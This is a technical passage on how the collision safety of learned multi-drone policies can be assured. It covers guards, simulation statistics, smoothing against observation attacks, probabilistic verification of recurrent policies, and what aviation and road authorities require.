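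The rate condition probably fails in some states. VSMANC's barrier function takes as input the positions of a drone and its neighbours, but not their velocities. In the published equations of motion, an acceleration changes the velocity at the next step and the position only at the step after that. If a drone at the edge of the danger zone is already moving into it, no action it takes can stop the barrier function from falling at the next step.

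Marabou also checks only an imitation of the barrier function, a smaller ReLU network that Zhang and colleagues trained because the original contains operations that verifiers cannot handle and would take too long to verify. They compared the two networks on 100 random states by whether each violated the safety constraints. The best imitation had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean its violations matched the original's exactly. They acknowledge that this step loses some rigour and may weaken the guarantee. As with the decision trees, a proof about the imitation does not carry over to the original.

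VSMANC proves, at most, that an imitation of the barrier function has the right signs for one drone's view of its surroundings. No team of any size has been proved free of collisions, and the tests with 1,024 drones are not a proof. The barrier function also appears to influence the controller only through training, so an engineer who wants a guard in flight would still have to add one.

Marzari and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". This is clearly true of VSMANC, which adds a second neural network that needs verifying. But shifting the burden can be a large gain when the new problem is easier. An engineer can check the formula for two braking drones in a few lines, which nobody can do for a recurrent policy. The remaining work is then mostly to justify the assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drones. Marzari and colleagues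 also note that shields have so far been demonstrated mainly in small, discrete settings, which fits the two or three agents in Adalat and colleagues' experiments.

### What a guard can secure

A guard can make a proof of the policy unnecessary for collision avoidance if several conditions hold. The robots must start in a state from which the guard can keep them safe, and the model of their motion must be accurate or allow for its errors. Measurements and any messages the guard uses must arrive in time, other robots must behave as assumed, and the guard must always have a permitted action left. Even then, an authority may not accept the guard as evidence.

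Such a guard does not ensure that the team finishes its task. Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees met the collision limit but captured all targets too rarely, and blocking some of their moves would not by itself change that. Training with the guard in place can help. Brorholt and colleagues found that this led to much better policies for the same amount of training.

In principle, a shield could also enforce a deadline by treating it as unsafe to reach step 200 with targets uncaptured. But it would then need a way to complete the task on time from every state it permits, which is hard to provide when the drones cannot see distant targets. An engineer who had such a method could use it to control the drones directly and would have little need for the network.

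A collision guard also does not ensure that communication is useful. A barrier function can be designed to keep the drones within radio range of each other, but it does not constrain what they transmit, so a drone that finds a target and never reports it still satisfies every guard described here.

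## How much assurance can simulation runs give?

An engineer who has neither a proof nor a guard can still simulate the network. Farooq and Iqbal simulated their original networks to check the results from the decision trees, but such runs are also evidence on their own. A run from a randomly drawn start has an unknown probability p of containing a collision, and counting the collisions in many independent runs is enough to put an upper limit on p.

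The calculation does not involve the size of the network or the number of joint states. Memory, attention and learned messages do not affect it either, because the simulator runs the network without analysing it. A full episode takes 1,000 network evaluations for five drones (5 × 200 steps) and 1,400 for seven, while the number of joint states grows from about 10²⁸ to 10³⁹. The number of runs depends on how small a probability the engineer wants to establish.

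### Runs without a failure

If the probability of a collision is p, then n independent runs are all free of collisions with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of a collision in each run is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 299 independent runs is just under 5%. An engineer who sees no collision in 299 runs can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. The 95% describes the test, which a team with p of 1% or more would pass at most one time in twenty.

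For small p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p, so 10,000 runs without a collision show that p is below about 0.03%. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs. For the 1% limit, 99.9% confidence takes 688 runs instead of 299. If an engineer tests 18 properties at once and wants 95% confidence that no wrong one passes, 586 runs without a failure are enough. Lowering the limit takes many more runs, with a limit ten times lower needing ten times as many.

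Aviation rules set a target of about one per billion hours for the most serious failures. To show this rate with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of flight. If each step in the grid task represented one second, that would take 54 billion full episodes. A computer simulating a thousand episodes a second would finish in about 20 months, and a large cluster could finish in days. A detailed flight simulator is much slower, and its own errors would have to change the failure rate by less than one in a billion per hour.

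### Twenty collisions in 10,000 runs

The runs do not have to be free of failures. Farooq and Iqbal's networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, which is about 20 collisions. The exact upper limit is the value of p at which 20 or fewer collisions would have a probability of only 5%:

Σₖ₌₀²⁰ (10,000 choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

The solution is p ≈ 0.29%. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.31%. Both are well below the required 1%, and even 83 collisions would have been few enough to meet that requirement. The simulation therefore supports the collision claim for the network itself, without a tree or a PRISM model.

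Farooq and Iqbal used five random seeds, which may mean that they trained five teams and pooled the results. If so, the limit of 0.29% applies to a team picked at random from the five, and it could be too low for a particular team. In the worst case, all 20 collisions came from one team's 2,000 episodes, and that team's upper limit would be about 1.45%. An engineer should therefore run the full test on the networks that will fly.

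The engineer also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the limit drops below 1% gets several chances to pass by luck, so the confidence is lower than 95%. The same happens if someone tests many trained teams and reports only the best one. If the true collision rate is 0.2%, a test with 299 runs has a 45% chance of failing because of at least one collision. A test that allows one collision needs 473 runs.

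A limit of 1% per episode is also lenient. Even at a collision rate of 0.2%, a team that flies ten episodes a day would have about seven collisions a year.

### The simulator and the starting positions

Assurance from simulation runs, like a proof, applies only to the simulated model. If the simulator leaves out gusts of wind or weak batteries, more runs will not reveal the collisions those conditions cause.

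The starting positions must also come from the distribution the team will meet in use. Suppose 1% of random placements are crowded, 20% of crowded starts lead to a collision, and no other starts do. The average collision rate is then 0.2%, but a team that always takes off from a crowded corner would collide in one run out of five.

If no starting placement is more than k times as likely in use as in the simulation, and everything else is the same, the collision probability in use is at most k times the simulated one. With k = 3, the limit of 0.29% becomes 0.87%, which still meets the requirement. With k = 4, it becomes 1.16%, which is too high, so the engineer needs new runs or more of them.

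### Making rare failures more frequent

When failures are rare, most ordinary runs provide little information about them. Suppose two drones collide only if a sensor fails at three steps in a row, and it fails independently at each step with a probability of 1%. The collision probability is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no collisions. Importance sampling makes the events that lead to failure more frequent in the simulation, then corrects the estimated failure probability to account for this.

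If the simulator raises the probability of a sensor failure to 50%, an eighth of the runs end in a collision. Each of these runs gets the weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one. Multiplying ⅛ by this weight gives one in a million again, and a thousand runs are now enough to estimate the collision probability to within about 16%.

The method depends on knowing what causes failures. If drones also collide because of a rare combination of messages, simulations that make sensor failures more frequent may never produce that combination. The estimated collision rate will then be too low, possibly with a small margin of error that makes it look reliable.

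Splitting requires less knowledge of the cause. The simulator saves the states in which two drones first come within, say, 8 cells of each other, and starts many new runs from them. It then saves the states from those runs in which the gap first falls below 4, and repeats the process until some runs end in a collision. If there are six such stages and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the collision probability is 0.1⁶, again one in a million. At a thousand runs per stage, this estimate takes 6,000 runs.

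Splitting works only if runs from the same state can turn out differently. The grid follows fixed rules, so unless the policies choose at random, every copy would repeat the same run. An engineer could instead use importance sampling to draw crowded starting positions more often. Marzari and colleagues still list rare failures over long runs among the open challenges for learned policies.

### When someone searches for the worst case

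Random simulation runs give little assurance about inputs that an attacker chooses. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) tested a shared policy that steers four agents to their goals on an 8 by 8 grid. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 window in three layers, which show obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal, for a total of 75 binary values. With correct observations, 95.8% of agents reached their goals.

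Ahmed then altered these numbers in 21 settings. Ten settings used small changes calculated to alter the agent's action, and the other eleven imitated sensor faults such as random noise. In the worst setting, only three of 120 agents (2.5%) reached their goals. No number of ordinary runs could have revealed this, because the numbers in those runs are always zero or one.

A search for the worst case can also miss it. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to an attack that calculates its change in one step and alters each number by up to 0.2. An attack with the same limit that refines its change over ten steps should do more damage, but the most damaging of five attempts still left 72.5% of agents successful. Ahmed does not claim that any of these results is the true worst case.

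Randomised smoothing uses samples to make a claim about every small change to an input. The drone adds random noise to its observation many times, runs the policy on each noisy copy and takes the action that wins most often. If the noise follows a bell curve with spread σ, the winner has a probability of at least p_A and every other action at most p_B, then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

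can alter the choice. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.13. The formula holds for a network of any size, but the engineer has to estimate p_A and p_B from samples, so the result comes with a confidence level.

Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended this to teams in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. "Certified" here means a statistical guarantee of this kind. Their method computes a radius for each agent and uses the smallest for the team. Each radius has some chance α of being wrong, so for N agents the chance that at least one is wrong can reach Nα. Five drones over 200 steps would need 1,000 tests, and at α = 1% up to ten would be wrong on average. Mu and colleagues limit the expected share of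 wrong results among those accepted, which allows larger radii but is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any error.

They also computed a lower limit on the team's reward. When a test cannot settle an agent's action, their program follows the agent's two most frequent actions and reports the lowest reward on any branch. In a game with four agents, the guaranteed reward was 14 for changes of up to 0.036, and the worst attack they tried reduced the actual reward to 14.4, so the limit was nearly as high as it could be. But the changes it covers are tiny, and each state required 10,000 noisy samples.

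Noise also makes many policies perform worse. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed agents earned notably less reward than unsmoothed ones and gained little or nothing under attack. It proposes training agents for smoothing from the start and reports better results with and without attacks.

Ahmed used smoothing as a training aid. Training on disturbed observations and rewarding a large radius raised the worst result under attack from 2.5% to 77.5% and left success on correct observations at 95%. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, which had about 65% success on correct observations. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy. The guaranteed radius averaged 0.14, while a change of 0.2 in all 75 numbers has a size of 1.73, so the guarantee does not cover the improvement under attack, which is an experimental result.

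Smoothing also guarantees only that the action stays the same, even if that action steers the drone into another one. It suits continuous observations better than discrete codes, because code 18 is not a slightly disturbed version of code 17. For messages, the vote over subsets that Sun and colleagues propose plays a similar role.

### Sampling what a policy might remember

RNN-ProVe, which Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, tests a recurrent policy on a sample of hidden states. For a chosen situation, it estimates the share of feasible hidden states, meaning those that real histories can produce, in which the policy takes an unwanted action:

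1. During training, record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. Train a second network, the classifier, to recognise feasible hidden states.
3. Draw hidden states at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each of these and count the unwanted actions.

The stated guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the estimate is within ε of the true share. The error ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate, the uncertainty in that rate and the sampling error. To keep the sampling error within ε′ with probability 1 − δ′, the method needs

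N ≥ ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²)

accepted hidden states. For ε′ = 2% and δ′ = 0.05%, N is 10,368.

Marzari and Marchesini tested single agents that had to avoid obstacles and pairs of agents that had to push a box together. In the box-pushing task, the unwanted action was failing to push when in front of the box. The table gives average shares of unwanted actions, with ε in percentage points at 99% confidence.

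| Task | Recurrent units | Exact solver | RNN-ProVe | Stated error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | no result in 45 min | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 |
| Two agents, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% in 0.02 s | 1.76 |
| Two agents, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% in 0.05 s | 2.12 |

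The classifier greatly affects the result. Without it, sampling gave 23.87% for the smallest task, because most random hidden states never arise from a real history. Marzari and Marchesini could also determine the feasible states exactly in that task, and using the learned classifier instead hardly changed the result. For the 8 by 8 grid, the exact solver relied on the same learned classifier, so the close agreement confirms only the sampling, not the classifier.

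The guarantee is less secure for the larger tasks. The theorem uses the share of unwanted actions among all hidden states, while the table reports the share among accepted states only. On the 16 by 16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases and accepted about 12.7% of the samples. If all these errors were wrong acceptances and were as common among the samples as in the test cases, about 13% of the accepted states would be infeasible. The estimate could then be off by far more than 2.61 percentage points.

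RNN-ProVe assesses each agent separately, so its result for two agents is the share for the worse agent, not the rate at which the pair fails. If a mistake by either agent spoils the push, the pair's failure rate could be up to twice as high. Even if the result is accepted as it stands, an estimate of 1.73% with an error of 2.12 points could not show that a rate is below 1%.

RNN-ProVe gives every accepted hidden state the same weight, whether the policy reaches it on most runs or almost never, so a share of 13% does not mean that 13% of runs end in a collision. Such a share suggests that the policy's choice depends heavily on its history, which can help an engineer decide where to look for faults.

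Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method covers only discrete states, actions and observations, and that very rare violations require very large samples. The samples are so large partly because of the formula used to calculate their size. For a sampling error of 0.01% at 99% confidence, it requires about 265 million accepted states, while the exact calculation for runs without a failure would need only about 46,000 to show a failure rate below 0.01%.

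### Mapping the unsafe inputs

An engineer may want to know every input that leads to an unsafe action, or how large the unsafe region is. Marzari and colleagues note that computing either exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, whereas NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count of zero means that no unsafe input exists. Marzari and Marchesini prove that measuring the unsafe part of the feasible hidden states is also #P-hard.

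Approximate methods can be far faster than exact ones. On VCAS, a benchmark based on networks that advise pilots whether to climb or descend, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. PREMAP, which computes bounds, covered 90.8% in 12.8 seconds without error. On a harder benchmark, in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation, RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds and PREMAP 78.7% in 656 seconds.

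If a map covers 90% of the unsafe region, an input outside it may still be unsafe. An engineer can use the map to guide further training or to set where a guard intervenes. To prove that the remaining inputs are safe, the engineer needs an outer bound that contains every unsafe input. Marzari and colleagues report that methods for computing such bounds exist but still scale poorly to large policies.

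## What do aviation and road authorities require?

An authority approves a whole product or operation, and a neural network is only one part of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* defines safety assurance as all the activities and documents that justify accepting the remaining risk. The justification can include tests, development records and limits on where the aircraft may fly, as well as a proof about the policy. According to the roadmap, industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, so an engineer with a learned policy has to agree on one with the authority.

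### Tracing requirements to code

The established standard for conventional airborne software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, publishes as ED-12C. It grades software from Level A, where an error could be catastrophic, to Level E, where an error has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones and link these to the source code and the tests. A reviewer can then check that the code meets every requirement and that all of it serves a purpose.

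The program that runs a neural network can pass this review because it is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can point to the weights that implement "never fly up in the top row". The FAA likewise notes that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. The only decision in a ReLU is whether its input is positive. A single test of an ACAS Xu network could exercise both outcomes if some units are active and others inactive. That test would fully cover the loop that computes the ReLUs, but it would try only one of up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units.

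The aviation software standard DO-178C does not require a formal proof, but its supplement DO-333 lets developers use one in place of some reviews and tests if they justify that the method is sound. Airbus has already used program proofs instead of some unit tests for conventional flight software. If a tool's verdict replaces a verification step, the tool itself may need qualification, which matters for neural network verifiers given the false proofs at VNN-COMP. DO-333 also does not specify what property of a trained network would meet its requirements.

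### Europe: guidance first, then rules

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has set out its approach in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, published in March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with one. It adds "learning assurance" to conventional development, with objectives for the training data, the training process and the trained model. Developers must define the system's operating conditions and show that their data represent them.

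A learned swarm policy fits this guidance poorly. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, because the training data depend on what the policy does as it trains. The engineer would have to assure the simulator and the reward instead. A swarm that makes decisions without a person would probably also exceed Level 2.

The proposed Issue 03, which EASA has released for a ten-week consultation, addresses both gaps. EASA says it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and explores Level 3 AI. However, it is still draft guidance, so an applicant cannot rely on it as an agreed route to approval.

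EASA's binding framework is further behind. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency opened a consultation in November 2025 on NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and, according to Unmanned Airspace, cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, which explains why the first proposal omits reinforcement learning.

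EASA accepts formal proof as one possible source of evidence. In the ForMuLA project with the aerospace company Collins, EASA found that formal methods can help meet certain objectives in Issue 02, including those on a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The test case was a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, to support maintenance on the ground. The project therefore provides little evidence about using formal proof for a network that steers an aircraft for 200 steps.

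### The American roadmap

The FAA's roadmap sets out a strategy but no procedure for approving a neural network. None of its seven guiding principles calls for formal proof. One principle is to use existing aviation requirements unless they turn out to be inadequate, and another is to start with lower-risk applications and develop assurance methods from that experience.

The most relevant principle for the drones is the distinction between learned AI, which stays under the designer's control after training, and learning AI, which adapts during operation. A policy with frozen weights is learned AI even if it has memory, because the rule that updates its hidden state in flight stays fixed. If the drones kept training in flight, any proof or test of the original weights would soon be out of date.

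The FAA also insists that AI be treated as an algorithm, never as a person who can be responsible. The designer remains accountable for the system's performance, so an applicant could not excuse a collision by explaining that the drones' messages came from training rather than from an engineer.

### A standard still in draft

In 2019 EUROCAE and the US-based standards organisation SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. One of its first documents, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, is a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI. The committee's main project is a new process standard, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

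The standard is behind schedule. A draft went out for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Because the standard is still a draft, it does not yet require formal proof or anything else.

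Publication alone will not settle the requirements for swarms. EUROCAE lists a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. It includes a gap analysis, which identifies what a standard is missing, but those gaps will still need to be filled afterwards.

The committee's page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is misleading for many trained policies. A network with fixed weights that always picks the highest-scoring action will pick the same action every time it gets the same inputs on the same hardware and software, but it is difficult to certify because nobody designed its responses.

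### Small drones: approving the operation

Many drones fly without an aircraft certificate. European rules divide drone operations into three categories. Low-risk flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, the specific category requires authorisation for the operation, and the certified category resembles traditional aviation. A swarm used for inspection or search would usually fall into the specific category.

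Operators in that category can use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The operator describes the flight, the aircraft, the crew and the area.
2. The drone's size and speed and the number of people below determine the ground risk.
3. The airspace determines the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft.
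4. Together, these risks give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
5. The operator meets a list of safety objectives, with stronger evidence at higher levels, and shows that the drone will stay within its permitted area.

This procedure does not require a formal proof about the policy. At low levels, an operator's declarations and test results may be enough for many objectives, but at high levels the authority expects evidence much closer to what it would for a certified aircraft. An operator can lower the level by flying over an empty field.

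An operator of several drones has to account for failures that affect the whole team. If five drones run the same network, one bad message or one unusual gust could send all five off course. Separate reliability figures for each drone would not show this risk. The operator also has to explain in the application how the crew monitors the team and what a person can still do when several drones need attention at once. In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones forbid one pilot from flying more than one at a time, so operators such as drone-show companies need a waiver.

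SORA's air-risk model concerns collisions with crewed aircraft. If two drones of the same team collide over an empty field, the collision may therefore cost the operator money but pose little risk to anyone else. If they collide over a crowd, the falling parts count as ground risk. The property "no two drones ever occupy the same cell" may matter a great deal to an authority or hardly at all, depending on where the team flies.

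### How a guard counts

ASTM F3269, a voluntary industry practice, applies a guard with a backup controller to aircraft functions too complex to assure by conventional means. Developers concentrate the assurance effort on the guard, the backup and the inputs they rely on.

The practice does not require a proof of the complex function, which can be a neural network. Following it does not guarantee approval, because the authority decides whether the limits are adequate and the guard is independent enough. For example, a guard that reads the same faulty position sensor as the network could fail with it.

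A geographical limit is comparatively easy to justify for a single drone. If the drone crosses a line, an independent device can cut its motors, provided that the drone can fall there safely. Such a device is well suited to SORA's requirement that the drone stay within its area, but less suitable for keeping drones apart, because a drone whose motors are cut may fall onto another.

### Road vehicles and the safety case

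Standards for automated road vehicles rely more on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a general claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For a team of delivery robots, one claim might be that the robots always stop before a collision. A proof about the brakes' control logic and measurements of the brakes on wet roads could together support this claim, but the proof would add little without the measurements.

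UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, including those with machine learning. It lists topics that the safety case must address and calls for independent assessment and monitoring in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and covers the whole life of an AI component, from its safety requirements and data to its behaviour after release. Formal analysis can serve as evidence under both, but neither requires a proof about a neural network for approval.

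UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, sets legal approval requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. While active, the system must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. To approve a vehicle type, an authority and its technical service examine the manufacturer's documents and safety processes and test the vehicle. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that also relies on a safety case, tests and monitoring. The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale, since manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

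These rules concern individual vehicles in traffic and contain no established method for a group of cars whose networks have learned their own messages. Standard formats for communication between vehicles, by contrast, have fixed fields such as position and speed.

### Where does the 1% limit come from?

The collision limit in the grid task looks like a regulatory target. Farooq and Iqbal, citing the 1983 edition of FAA Advisory Circular 90-48, write that it specifies a probability of less than 1% for loss of separation in drone operations.

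The current edition of the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) contains no such limit. It advises human pilots on how to look out for other aircraft, and is neither mandatory nor a regulation. Drones appear in it only as traffic for pilots to watch for. Its most prominent figures are reaction times, which add up to 12.5 seconds from seeing another aircraft to starting an avoiding manoeuvre.

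The 1% limit is also missing from the previous, cancelled edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2016). The researchers cite an older edition, the FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983). According to the agency's summary, that edition also alerts pilots to the hazards of midair collisions and the human errors behind them. A probability limit for unmanned aircraft would be very surprising in pilot advice from 1983, so the 1% is probably the researchers' own choice.

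Even if the 1% limit existed, the team would not meet it. In the PRISM model, the drones kept their minimum separation in 97.2% of runs, so they lost it in 2.8%. Loss of separation means coming too close, which happens more often than a collision. Farooq and Iqbal apply the 1% limit to collisions and allow a loss of separation in up to 5% of runs.

### Targets in different units

Authorities use numerical targets, but for different events and in different units. For airliners, the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which guidance translates as one in a billion per flight hour. DO-178C's levels determine how rigorously software must be developed. They do not assign it a failure rate, so an engineer does not have to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by testing the software alone.

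SORA associates each level with a rate at which the operator may lose control of the drone. It also uses a risk ratio, which is the probability that an encounter leads to a collision when the avoidance system is used, divided by the probability when it is not. European rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative figure for deaths per hour of operation.

| Context | Event | Target |
|---|---|---|
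| Airliner systems | failure that prevents safe flight and landing | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| SORA, level II | loss of control of a drone | about 10⁻² per flight hour |
| SORA, level VI | loss of control of a drone | about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour |
| SORA, busiest airspace | collision with a crewed aircraft | at most 0.1 times the risk per encounter without avoidance |
| EU, fully automated vehicles | death | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation, indicative |
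| Farooq and Iqbal's task | collision within the team | 1% per episode |

To compare the last row with the others, an engineer has to know how long an episode lasts. If each step takes one second, an hour contains 18 full episodes. A collision probability of 1% per episode then means 0.18 collisions per hour, or about one every five and a half hours.

An episode with five drones amounts to about 0.28 drone flight hours. If each collision destroys two drones, the 1% limit allows 0.072 losses per flight hour, and the 0.2% measured for the original networks corresponds to about 0.014. That would meet SORA's level I figure of about 0.1 but would be slightly too high for level II. These rates are inversely proportional to the assumed length of a step, so steps of a tenth of a second would make them ten times higher.

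### What has been approved?

The published standard for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses lookup tables, not a neural network. Engineers computed the tables in advance with dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible collisions to find the best advisory in each situation. Researchers later trained neural networks to compress the tables from about two gigabytes to a few megabytes, and Katz and colleagues verified those networks. Many verification papers use "the ACAS Xu networks", which may give the false impression that authorities have already accepted a neural network. The FAA describes the ACAS X family as using risk models "developed through machine learning", a phrase that could refer to either tables or networks.

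Neural networks operate in approved vehicles. Waymo's driverless taxis use them and carry passengers under California permits. Mercedes-Benz received approval under UN Regulation No. 157 for a system that relies partly on learned perception. Skydio's drones use neural networks to detect obstacles, and operators fly them under ordinary drone rules and waivers. Each approval covers a vehicle or an operation together with its other safeguards. None of them shows that an authority has accepted or required a formal proof of the network.

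In a US military research programme, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed fighter, with safety pilots on board. The test took place under special supervision and did not establish a route to civil certification.

Some approved systems in civil aviation coordinate by exchanging messages. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, coordinates its advisories when two equipped aircraft meet. According to the FAA's 2016 circular, one pilot may hear "climb" while the other hears "descend". Designers defined in advance what the messages between aircraft mean, and every equipped aircraft uses the same protocol.

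No fielded swarm is publicly known to use both a learned joint policy and learned messages. Authorities routinely approve large drone shows, but the aircraft in them normally follow paths that a designer planned and checked before take-off.
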